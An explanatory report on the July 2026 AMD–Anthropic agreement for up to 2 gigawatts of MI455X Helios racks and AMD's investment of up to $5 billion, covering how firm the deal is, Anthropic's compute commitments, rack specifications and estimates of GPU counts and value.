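# The July 2026 AMD–Anthropic deal: 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips and an investment of up to $5 billion

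## Who are AMD and Anthropic, and why are AI chips sold by the gigawatt?

On July 22, 2026, the chipmaker AMD and the AI company Anthropic announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newest AI chips, starting in the first half of 2027. The size of this very large order is stated in gigawatts, a unit of electric power. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic by buying its shares.

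### AMD and its distance from Nvidia

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is a company in Santa Clara, California, that designs processors for personal computers, games consoles and data centers. Its data-center chips include EPYC central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in any server, and Instinct graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made for graphics, but their parallel design also suits them to training AI models and to inference, which means running the finished models for users.

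A leading AI model is far too large for one GPU, so chipmakers wire many GPUs together in a cabinet called a rack. AMD's rack, Helios, holds 72 GPUs along with CPUs and networking equipment, and it works as one machine. Anthropic is to use Helios racks built around the MI455X, a GPU in AMD's MI450 Series. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), a Helios rack has 31 terabytes of fast memory, 50 percent more than Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin system. The extra memory is a selling point because a model has to stay in memory while it runs. The racks come with ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs, which includes a compiler that converts a customer's model into a form the chips can execute. ROCm is the counterpart of CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI engineers learned on.

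Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue is more than twelve times AMD's. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. AMD's revenue for its own third quarter was $8.5 billion, a company record, according to Kovar (2026), *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. The gap in AI chips alone is probably wider, because AMD's figure includes fast-growing sales of ordinary server CPUs. Nvidia's data-center revenue also grew faster over the year, by 110 percent compared with AMD's 97 percent. However, AMD only began shipping the MI455X in volume during that quarter, so its results include little of what Helios might earn.

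AMD was still a smaller company at the time of the Anthropic deal. AMD (2026) reported total revenue of $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, when its Helios racks were just beginning to ramp up. But the company had a few very large customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. In February 2026 AMD announced an agreement with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts more. Two days before the Anthropic announcement, AMD said Microsoft was putting Helios racks into its cloud data centers.

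### Anthropic and its shortage of computing

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five colleagues and still run it as chief executive and president. The company makes Claude, a family of large language models that businesses use for programming, accounting and other office work. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 ahead of its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

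Most of Anthropic's income depends directly on how much computing it can supply. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Each request these customers send occupies chips until Claude finishes answering. Anthropic therefore needs more chips as it adds customers, whereas older software companies could add a customer at almost no cost.

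Anthropic gained customers very quickly. By May 2026 its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, Fortune (2026) reported. First-half revenue was $16.28 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue had more than doubled in three months, and most data centers take longer than that to build.

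In its prospectus, Anthropic said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and admitted that it had underestimated its needs in the past, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A provider short of compute can cap how much each customer uses, let answers slow down and sometimes fail, or take chips away from training its next model. Anthropic's rivals faced the same choices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July 2026 that his company had to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train" (*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*). He doubted that the shortage would ease soon.

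In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, because demand had outrun what it had reserved. That figure comes from the amended prospectus of November 2, as analyzed in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Revenue for the quarter reached $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to this emergency buying. Anthropic would have lost some of that revenue without the extra chips, but the cost of running short helps to explain why it would sign for chips from a fourth family of hardware.

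Anthropic already had other large sources of chips. Amazon is to provide up to 5 gigawatts of its own Trainium chips, with nearly 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Lands 2 GW Anthropic Deployment*. Google and the chip designer Broadcom are to supply 5 gigawatts of TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, from 2027. Anthropic gets Nvidia GPUs through cloud providers, chiefly under a $30 billion agreement for Microsoft's Azure. It also gets them from SpaceX, whose Colossus 1 data center has more than 220,000 and draws over 300 megawatts (0.3 gigawatts). Anthropic took all of that data center's capacity in May 2026 and has since signed for more from SpaceX.

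Anthropic already ran some work on an earlier AMD GPU, the Instinct MI355X. Using many kinds of chip takes effort, because software tuned for one runs badly or not at all on another. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building a software layer that assigns jobs to different hardware. Having several suppliers gives it some protection if one runs late, and some bargaining power. Anthropic also has reason to want suppliers that, like AMD, have no rival to Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first when computing is scarce.

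### Why the gigawatt

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. An order for 2 gigawatts of GPUs means as many chips, with the equipment around them, as that much power can run. AMD still ships racks, but the companies publicly state the size of the order in gigawatts, which doesn't fix the number of chips or the price.

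The unit caught on because power has become the hardest input to get. U.S. data centers need 56.1 gigawatts today, about 5.9 percent of the country's electricity, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects that to reach 194 gigawatts by 2035, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. BloombergNEF also predicts that supply will fall 19 gigawatts short, even after data centers install gas generators on their own sites. Anthropic's 2-gigawatt order from AMD would add between 3 and 4 percent to the power U.S. data centers need now if all of it were installed in the country.

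Gigawatts are also a practical unit for contracts that span several generations of chips, as AMD's agreement with Meta does. Chips change every year or two, and each generation draws a different amount of power and does a different amount of work, so a chip count means little over the life of such a contract. A power figure stays comparable from year to year, and landlords, utilities and lenders also need it. The drawback is that a gigawatt of one chip may do far more useful computing than a gigawatt of another, which the headline number doesn't show.

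Power, buildings and chips have to be ready at the same time, but their contracts run for different lengths of time. According to Global Data Center Hub's account of Anthropic's prospectus, the company arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Some of its contracts for dedicated power and data-center space run for 20 years, because nobody will build a gas plant or extend a grid without a buyer who will pay for decades. Its leases on chips from Broadcom last five years. If the chips in such a lease arrived a year before the electricity, they would sit idle for a fifth of the term while newer models were already overtaking them. If the building was ready but the chips were late, Anthropic would owe rent with no revenue to cover it.

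Anthropic commits first to the parts that take longest. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (an accelerator is a GPU or similar AI chip). By June 30, 2026, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. The weak point is that Anthropic has to sign before it knows what customers will want. It owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers, Kahn notes, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

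Chipmakers have to plan in the same way, since a customer without a powered building cannot take delivery. In November 2026 an analyst asked AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, whether customers would have the land and financing for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD hardware due to be installed in 2027. Su replied that AMD had planned the sites with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. She was speaking to investors as the seller, and outsiders have no list of sites to check her answer against.

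Speed matters so much because switching on capacity a month early brings a gain of $1.3 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 gigawatts for 2026, rising to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, though the later figures are plans. AMD's 2 gigawatts would be about 13 percent of the 2028 total, a substantial addition to a supply that would still rely mainly on other companies' chips. They could do little for the shortage of mid-2026, because installation of the first full gigawatt only begins in 2027.

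### How a chip seller and its customer exchange shares

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. In large AI chip deals it has moved in both directions.

The seller may make an equity investment in its customer by buying shares. If a chipmaker pays $100 million for 1 percent of an AI company, the AI company can spend that cash on the chipmaker's products or, unless the contract forbids it, on something else. The chipmaker's stake could triple in value, or it could become worthless, in which case the chipmaker would lose both its money and a customer. If the AI company sells the shares to buyers it has chosen, outside any public offering, the sale is a private placement. In this deal, AMD is the seller and has committed to invest in Anthropic, its customer.

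The seller may instead give the customer a claim on its own shares, usually through a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. In these deals, that price is close to nothing. Suppose a chipmaker's shares trade at $100, and it grants a customer a warrant for 10 million shares at one cent each, in two equal installments, or tranches. The first tranche vests, meaning the customer can buy those shares, only after the customer has installed 100 megawatts of chips. The customer can then pay $50,000 for shares worth $500 million. The second tranche vests after the next 100 megawatts.

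A warrant of this kind works much like a bulk discount that the seller pays in shares instead of cash. The cost falls on the seller's existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. OpenAI's agreement with AMD includes such a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as deployments grow, according to *AMD and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership* (2025).

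Both methods are forms of vendor financing, in which a seller helps fund its own customer. An order that the seller partly funds is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer funds alone, and the larger the seller's share, the weaker the evidence. For example, $100 million of help would be alarming on a $200 million order but would hardly matter on a $10 billion one.

A seller can also help a customer without any shares changing hands, by offering a backstop, which is a promise to cover the customer's rent or debt if the customer cannot pay. The seller pays nothing upfront, and a young company can borrow or rent on an older company's credit. Anthropic already benefits from a backstop. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed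 $29 billion. The Wall Street Journal has reported that AMD might also backstop some of the debt for future Anthropic data centers, but the July 22 announcement contains no such promise.

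## What did the two companies agree in July 2026, and how firm is it?

Anthropic has said it will install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, but the July 22 announcement doesn't show that it must buy any particular number. AMD's side is somewhat clearer. AMD wrote that it "has committed" to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but did not use that word for Anthropic's deployment. It later recorded investment commitments of the same size in a quarterly report.

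### How the deal came about

Rumors of a large AMD order from Anthropic were circulating three months before the announcement. In *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*, published on April 17, 2026, Mujtaba cited "recent chatter" that Anthropic would put MI450 GPUs in its servers, but named no source. He attributed the move to a chip shortage that had AI companies turning to every supplier with stock, and noted that Anthropic had just signed for more of Google's TPUs. The rumor was right about the customer and the chip, but it is poor evidence of how far any talks had got by April.

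Morningstar's *AMD*, an analyst's note on the deal, reports that the rumors returned in the days before the announcement. The Wall Street Journal then reported the deal before the companies announced it, according to AInauten's *AMD commits up to $5 billion to Anthropic*. AMD and Anthropic confirmed it on July 22, the first day of Advancing AI, a two-day event where AMD was promoting its new Helios system. The timing may reflect AMD's wish to name a famous customer on the day it launched the system.

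AMD presented the order as an extension of Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X. AMD did not say how many of those older chips Anthropic was using, or whether Anthropic owned or rented them.

### What each company promised

Anthropic's main promise is that it "will deploy" Helios racks. The phrase "up to 2 gigawatts" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Anthropic could install 300 megawatts and stop without breaking the announced terms. AMD said deployment of the first gigawatt would start "beginning in the first half of 2027" but gave no date for finishing it, so switching on a few racks in June 2027 would satisfy that wording. AMD gave no dates for the second gigawatt.

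The verb "deploy" also leaves open who will buy the GPUs. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic "will purchase" them, but AMD's announcement does not say that. BTW Media raises the possibility that a cloud provider or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, could buy the racks and rent them to Anthropic. Anthropic could still fairly say that it had deployed them. This affects how firm the order is, because the company that owes AMD the money might then not be Anthropic.

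The companies were more exact about the equipment. Anthropic is to use AMD's Helios racks with MI455X GPUs, EPYC "Venice" CPUs, Pensando networking and ROCm software, so nearly all the main computing parts will be AMD's own. A day later, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) applied the name MI455X to all 2 gigawatts. Naming a single chip puts a rough time limit on the order. By 2029, with newer generations on sale, Anthropic would be unlikely to want to fill a new building with GPUs from 2026. If the second gigawatt slipped that far, the companies would probably have to agree on a different chip and price.

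The other promises concern software and money. AMD and Anthropic agreed to use Claude to improve AMD's software in a "multiyear" collaboration of unspecified length. AMD "will also broadly adopt Claude" among its engineers and product developers. That makes AMD a customer of Anthropic, presumably a paying one, but the wording doesn't commit it to a number of users or a level of spending. AMD has also committed to invest "up to $5 billion in Anthropic in the future" in exchange for equity, which sets a maximum but no date.

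In a legal notice attached to the announcement, AMD labels the deployment, its timing, the engineering work and AMD's own investment as forward-looking statements. Under a 1995 U.S. law, shareholders generally cannot win damages over a failed prediction if the company marked it as a prediction and warned of the main risks. AMD's warnings include the loss of a major customer, shortages of parts such as memory, and uncertainty over orders and shipments. Companies attach similar notices to most announcements of future business, so this one does not indicate that AMD has unusual doubts about the deal. The notice does not affect what AMD and Anthropic owe each other, which depends on contracts they did not publish with the announcement.

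### Why Claude is to work on ROCm

AMD needs better software to sell chips to companies that learned to work on another company's chips. Engineers usually write an AI model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. Other software then breaks each step of the model into kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. The most common job in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. The same chip can do that job several times faster or slower depending on how the kernel divides the tables and when it moves each piece from slow to fast memory.

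Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and its engineers and customers have been tuning kernels for it ever since. ROCm dates from 2016 and has had far fewer users. It includes tools that translate CUDA code into a form AMD's chips can run, and the translated code often works but can be slow. Nvidia's GPUs run threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, while the MI355X runs them in groups of 64. A programmer who built a kernel around groups of 32 may have to redesign it to use all of the AMD chip, and sometimes to get correct answers.

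Anthropic is better placed than most buyers to make this change. It already runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, neither of which uses CUDA, so its engineers are used to rewriting code for unfamiliar hardware. But they have to maintain another set of kernels for AMD's chips. When researchers change the design of the next Claude model, engineers have to make it run fast on every kind of chip that will serve it.

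At this sc, small differences in software can waste a lot of hardware. Suppose Anthropic's best-tuned chips reached 80 percent of the speed it considered achievable, while its AMD chips reached only 60 percent. Its 2 gigawatts of AMD hardware would then do the work of 1.5 gigawatts tuned to the higher level, and Anthropic would be powering and housing the other half a gigawatt with no added output. These percentages are invented, but they show why AMD would want a customer's help with ROCm and why the customer would want to give it. AMD said at its July event that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per dollar than its leading competitor. Anthropic will see a gain like that only if its kernels run well on the system.

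The release describes two jobs for Claude. One is to "optimize workloads" for Instinct GPUs, which means making particular models and programs run faster on them. This suits a language model because a computer can check the results. Typically, the model writes a new kernel, and a test program runs it and a trusted older one on the same inputs. The model then receives any differences in the answers and the time each kernel took. It can repeat this hundreds of times overnight. AMD did not say whether it and Anthropic would work this way.

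Claude's other job is to speed up the development of ROCm itself, including its compiler and libraries, where mistakes are harder to catch. A faulty kernel usually gives a wrong answer in a test, whereas a fault in the software that lets thousands of GPUs exchange data may appear only after days of training and may be mistaken for a broken cable.

AMD publishes most of ROCm as open source, so improvements that it adds to the public version will also reach OpenAI and Meta, which are buying more Instinct GPUs than Anthropic. Anthropic could presumably keep the kernels for its own models private. The two companies have not announced who will own the code that Claude writes, and they set no speed target or deadline. BTW Media argues that the real test will be training and running Anthropic's own models at the power and workload levels that determine the cost of each token.

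### What the announcement leaves out

The announcement contains no price or chip count, though SiliconANGLE called the agreement a "multibillion-dollar deal".

The missing minimum matters more to how firm the deal is. Large supply contracts often include a "take-or-pay" clause, under which the customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. If Anthropic has accepted such a clause for 1 gigawatt, AMD can count on most of that money. Without one, AMD may have little more than a forecast of Anthropic's purchases. The announcement also gives no penalties for either side, so readers can't tell what Anthropic would owe if it took fewer racks, or whether it could cancel if AMD delivered them six months late.

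The release gives no end date and does not mention exclusivity. Anthropic almost certainly remains free to buy elsewhere. Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer, said in the release that using varied hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers also run well into the 2030s.

### What the companies' filings add

Public companies have to tell investors about their important obligations and can get into serious trouble for misstating them, so their filings are better evidence than a press release.

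AMD reported in August that, after its second quarter ended on June 27, it had "entered into investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion". It expects to invest the money through its 2028 fiscal year, "subject to certain contingencies". The disclosure doesn't name Anthropic, but the amount and timing match the July announcement, so it very probably refers to that deal. It shows that AMD had gone beyond a general intention to invest, although AMD could keep some or all of the money if the contingencies don't occur. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reported that in November Anthropic listed AMD as a proposed buyer of about $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares, within the $5 billion ceiling.

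The supply of chips is harder to trace. In its results of August 4, AMD named Anthropic among the AI labs and cloud providers where Helios "is being deployed". Deployment at Anthropic was not due to begin until 2027, so AMD was probably listing its customers loosely. The phrase doesn't show what any of them must buy.

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the prospectus it filed on October 26. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among them five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and one lease of chips, but no supply contract with AMD. This does not rule out a binding contract, because U.S. securities rules generally let a company leave out ordinary supply contracts unless its business depends substantially on them. The article also lists no cloud contract with Microsoft, although Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $44.9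 billion.

The prospectus does show how firm Anthropic's other supply agreements are. Zinner (2026) sets out their terms, which vary widely, in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic raised one of the figures in its November 2 amendment, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The table compares these terms with what AMD and Anthropic announced in July.

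| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Owed regardless of use. Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, but it can cancel capacity that never arrives. |
| Google (cloud contract) | At least $114.5 billion through July 2033 in the October filing; $121.3 billion in November | Owed regardless of use, with some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix. |
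| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Owed regardless of use, with some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix. |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Firm until January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. |
| Google and others (TPU purchase) | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic has committed to buy, but the amount depends on price, delivery and conditions for deployment. |
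| AMD | No amount in the July release | No minimum or right to cancel in the July release. |

Zinner's account of what Anthropic has agreed to pay has no entry for AMD, but the AMD purchase could be part of a larger total. In its November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The amendment lists $70.7 billion of this for the 12 months after September 30, 2026, so Anthropic drew up the schedule after it made the AMD deal. If the total includes the minimums owed to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as it probably does, more than $600 billion remains for other suppliers and landlords, enough to cover even a very large AMD order. EconoTimes doesn't break the total down by supplier, however, so it is unclear whether AMD's order is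 included.

Even if a breakdown of Anthropic's commitments didn't list AMD, Anthropic might still have an obligation under the deal. Anthropic left its TPU purchase out of the table of contractual commitments in the October prospectus, although it says it has committed to buy. If the AMD contract has similar conditions, Anthropic could have left it out too. If a cloud provider is buying the racks, Anthropic's obligation might appear as a lease or a cloud contract under that provider's name.

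### Is the second gigawatt an option or a commitment?

Many early reports treated the whole 2 gigawatts as settled. The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude* included "up to" in its text but not in its headline. The Energy Mag's *AMD, Anthropic Strike AI Chips Deal with up to 2 GW* (2026) described the deal as a large hardware commitment. Brown's statement in the release partly supports these reports. He said that Anthropic was "securing the capacity we need", and it couldn't secure much if AMD were free to ignore the arrangement.

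BTW Media disagrees and compares the agreement to "a set of options" rather than a finished sale, meaning that Anthropic can buy AMD's chips on a very large scale but doesn't have to. The wording fits this reading better, because only the first gigawatt has a date and "up to" would be an odd way to describe a quantity that Anthropic had to take. This reading also fits Anthropic's stated strategy of reserving data centers early and delaying the larger spending on chips. Waiting would let Anthropic see how well Claude runs on the first Helios racks, and how many customers it has by then, before paying for more.

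AMD has good reasons to resist such a loose arrangement. On June 27 it already had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments, largely for the wafers, substrates and components that go into its chips. It has to order these parts long before a customer takes delivery. If AMD reserved enough for a second gigawatt and Anthropic then declined, AMD would have to find another buyer quickly or be left with expensive inventory. It would therefore want a deposit, or at least a deadline for Anthropic's decision. AMD may also intend the investment to keep Anthropic to the plan. BTW Media reports that AMD will buy Anthropic shares as deployment reaches agreed milestones, which would give Anthropic a reason to keep installing racks but would not oblige it to do so.

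AMD's second gigawatt could work in several ways. It could be an agreement that either side can end, like Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which is worth "up to" $120.5 billion but can be ended by either company in 2027, when most of that money will still be unspent. It could be a commitment whose size depends on conditions, like Anthropic's TPU purchase. It could also be an option, which would give Anthropic the right to buy on terms already fixed, or only a shared target. The July announcement does not give Anthropic a right to the second gigawatt at any set price, so "option" may be too strong a word.

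The most likely arrangement is a binding order for some or all of the first gigawatt, with looser terms for the rest. AMD would take a large risk by building racks for early 2027 without an order, while both companies benefit from leaving later quantities open. This is an inference from their interests and the wording of the release, and a filing that discloses a minimum purchase could show that it is wrong. Until one appears, investors estimating AMD's future sales can reasonably treat the first gigawatt as probable and the second as possible.

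## How much hardware is 2 gigawatts, and what is it worth?

Two gigawatts would probably power between 520,000 and 590,000 of AMD's MI455X GPUs, in 7,200 to 8,200 Helios racks. At the latest price reported in the press, those racks would cost roughly $36 billion to $45 billion. AMD and Anthropic haven't published a chip count or a price, so these are estimates based on one rack's power draw and price. The power figure is fairly reliable, but the price is much less so.

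### Inside a Helios rack

A Helios rack is 1.2 meters wide, twice the width of the standard it replaces, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). It holds 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one 96-core EPYC "Venice" CPU, which prepares data and assigns work to the GPUs. That makes 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs per rack, the same totals AMD gives in its brochure, which also lists six trays of network switches.

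The switches let all 72 GPUs exchange data at a combined 260 terabytes per second, which allows the rack to work as one machine. A separate network connects the racks to each other. It uses AMD's Pensando "Vulcano" cards, with up to three 800-gigabit links for each GPU, and carries about 43 terabytes per second in and out of each rack. Because data can move six times as fast inside a rack, engineers try to keep the GPUs that exchange the most data in the same one. Another Pensando chip, "Salina", connects the rack to the rest of the data center.

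Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of memory, which adds up to 31 terabytes per rack. The memory is HBM4, which manufacturers build in stacks and mount beside the processor. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter occupies four bits. That is too much for one MI455X but less than 2 percent of a rack's memory. The rest can hold more copies of the model, or the data it stores for each customer's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

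Memory speed matters as much as size, because a GPU has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it writes an answer. Each MI455X can read 23.3 terabytes per second, enough to go through its whole memory about 54 times a second. AMD originally planned for 19.6 terabytes per second. Its product page, AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, still lists both numbers, but ServeTheHome lists the higher one in the specifications of the racks AMD is shipping.

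AMD's figure of 2.9 exaflops is the rack's theoretical peak speed at FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and so allows only 16 different values. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and each GPU contributes up to 0.04 of one. FP4 numbers are quick to multiply, and many models can answer questions well with them. At FP8, which uses eight bits, the rack's theoretical peak falls to 1.4 exaflops. Training usually needs more precise formats than FP4 for at least some of the work, so Anthropic would get less than 2.9 exaflops from a rack used for training. Real programs reach only part of either peak.

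### Gains over the MI355X and claims against Nvidia

The MI455X has four times the peak speed of Anthropic's current AMD chip, the MI355X, at FP4 and FP8, along with 2.9 times the memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the memory, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026). The MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts. ServeTheHome puts the MI455X above 2,000, though AMD has not disclosed the number. For an order measured in gigawatts, the most useful comparison is computing per watt. Even if the MI455X drew 2,800 watts, twice the MI355X's maximum, Anthropic would get twice the peak computing from the same power supply.

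AMD advertises a far larger gain. At the July launch, it said the MI455X produced 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X, based on its own measurements and calculations with DeepSeek V4 Flash. An AMD brochure for Helios had claimed a tenfold improvement. The chip's arithmetic and memory can't explain a 34-fold gain on their own. Much of it probably comes from linking 72 GPUs, whereas the MI355X usually sits in servers of eight. That helps most when a large model has to answer each user quickly. Anthropic might see a large gain on that kind of work and a much smaller one on other work.

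AMD mainly compares its rack with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. AMD (2026) claims 15 percent more peak FP4 computing, 50 percent more memory, 6 percent more memory bandwidth and 50 percent more bandwidth between racks. The memory claims match the published specifications. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists 20.7 terabytes of memory for Nvidia's rack and up to 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each of its GPUs.

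The computing claim is more doubtful. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, AMD leads per GPU, but Nvidia leads on the published figures for a whole rack. Since both racks hold 72 GPUs, the companies must be counting differently. AMD's footnotes refer to Nvidia's "dense" rate, which excludes shortcuts such as skipping zeros. Nvidia's headline figure is probably higher because it assumes some such shortcut. It is unclear whether Claude could benefit from that shortcut.

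AMD's claim of up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar depends on prices as well as speed. AMD modeled its rack and Nvidia's running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, then applied its own projection of each system's hourly cost. If Nvidia's system were about 23 percent cheaper than AMD projected, the advantage would disappear.

*AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that by November AMD's laboratory had measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on the model DeepSeek-R1, up to 30 percent more than Nvidia's published score for Vera Rubin. At that rate a full rack would produce about 1.5 million tokens a second. AMD used the "offline" setting of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which the machine receives all its requests at once, so the test measures total output, not how long each user waits. Nvidia had submitted its score to MLPerf, but AMD ran the test itself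 and did not submit the result.

No one appears to have independently tested the two racks side by side. The closest thing to a customer's report is an account from Anthropic's Tom Brown. SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD break the CUDA moat* says he described using Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's own inference software running on AMD hardware. This is an encouraging sign about the effort of switching, but making a model run on a new chip is much easier than making it run fast.

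### From gigawatts to chips

The best published figure for a rack's power is a maximum of 246 kilowatts. It comes from a data-center design by AMD and Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, according to the companies' release in Mining Weekly, *Schneider Electric and AMD Release First Helios Platform Reference Design* (2026). ServeTheHome reports that AMD has separately said the cooling system must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. The two figures should nearly match, since almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat.

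A data center also needs power for pumps, fans and chillers, and it loses some in transformers. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the site divided by the power reaching the computing equipment. The Schneider design can achieve a PUE of about 1.12, so a 246-kilowatt rack needs roughly 276 kilowatts at the site's grid connection. ABI Research (2026) describes that result as modeled and gives a range of 1.121 to 1.137. The industry average is closer to 1.5, according to Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026). New sites for liquid-cooled racks should do much better, because the average includes many older buildings.

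AMD and Anthropic have not said whether their 2 gigawatts covers only the chips, all the computing equipment or the whole site. The table shows how much this changes the answer. The rows for 200 and 250 kilowatts use round numbers for illustration and include cooling.

| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Racks per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt | GPUs in 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
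| GPUs alone, at 2 kilowatts each | 144 kW | 6,940 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Illustration: low rack power | 200 kW | 5,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 |
| Complete racks at maximum power | 246 kW | 4,070 | 293,000 | 585,000 |
| Illustration: high rack power | 250 kW | 4,000 | 288,000 | 576,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.12 | 276 kW | 3,630 | 261,000 | 523,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.5 | 369 kW | 2,710 | 195,000 | 390,000 |

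The first row is an upper limit, because the MI455X probably draws more than 2 kilowatts. It is also the least likely reading, because the GPUs can't run without CPUs, switches and cooling, and utilities and landlords have to supply power for all of it.

The two illustrations assume that racks usually run below their maximum. With a PUE of 1.12, a total of 250 kilowatts leaves 223 for the rack, about 91 percent of its limit, and a total of 200 leaves 179, or 73 percent. An operator could plan for such averages, since thousands of racks rarely peak at once, but it would need a way to slow some of them down when they did. Planning for averages is riskier during a large training run, because the GPUs work in step and their demand tends to rise together.

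The table leaves out storage, ordinary servers and the switches between racks, which also need power and so lower the GPU count. If they took 5 percent of the power available for a site's computing equipment, the 523,000 GPUs in the fifth row would fall to about 497,000.

The 2 gigawatts most likely refers to the power of either complete racks or an efficient whole site, and the two differ by only 12 percent. AMD has reason to count rack power because it sells what goes in the racks, while a company renting a data center would more naturally count what the site can supply. Either way, the full order is for more than half a million GPUs. Eight thousand of these racks, side by side, would stretch almost 10 kilometers. The Schneider design groups the racks in clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts of computing equipment, so 2 gigawatts would fill about 190 full clusters.

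### What the order is worth to AMD

AMD's management has not put a value on the Anthropic order, but it has given a rough revenue figure for a similar one. When AMD announced its agreement with Meta in February, its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said the deal should bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to the transcript from AMD (2026).

Taken literally, Hu's phrase covers $10 billion to $99 billion per gigawatt, or $20 billion to $198 billion for two. The word "significant" suggests AMD expects well above $10 billion per gigawatt. Meta is buying a custom version of the chip and can earn AMD shares as it buys, so its price per gigawatt may differ from Anthropic's.

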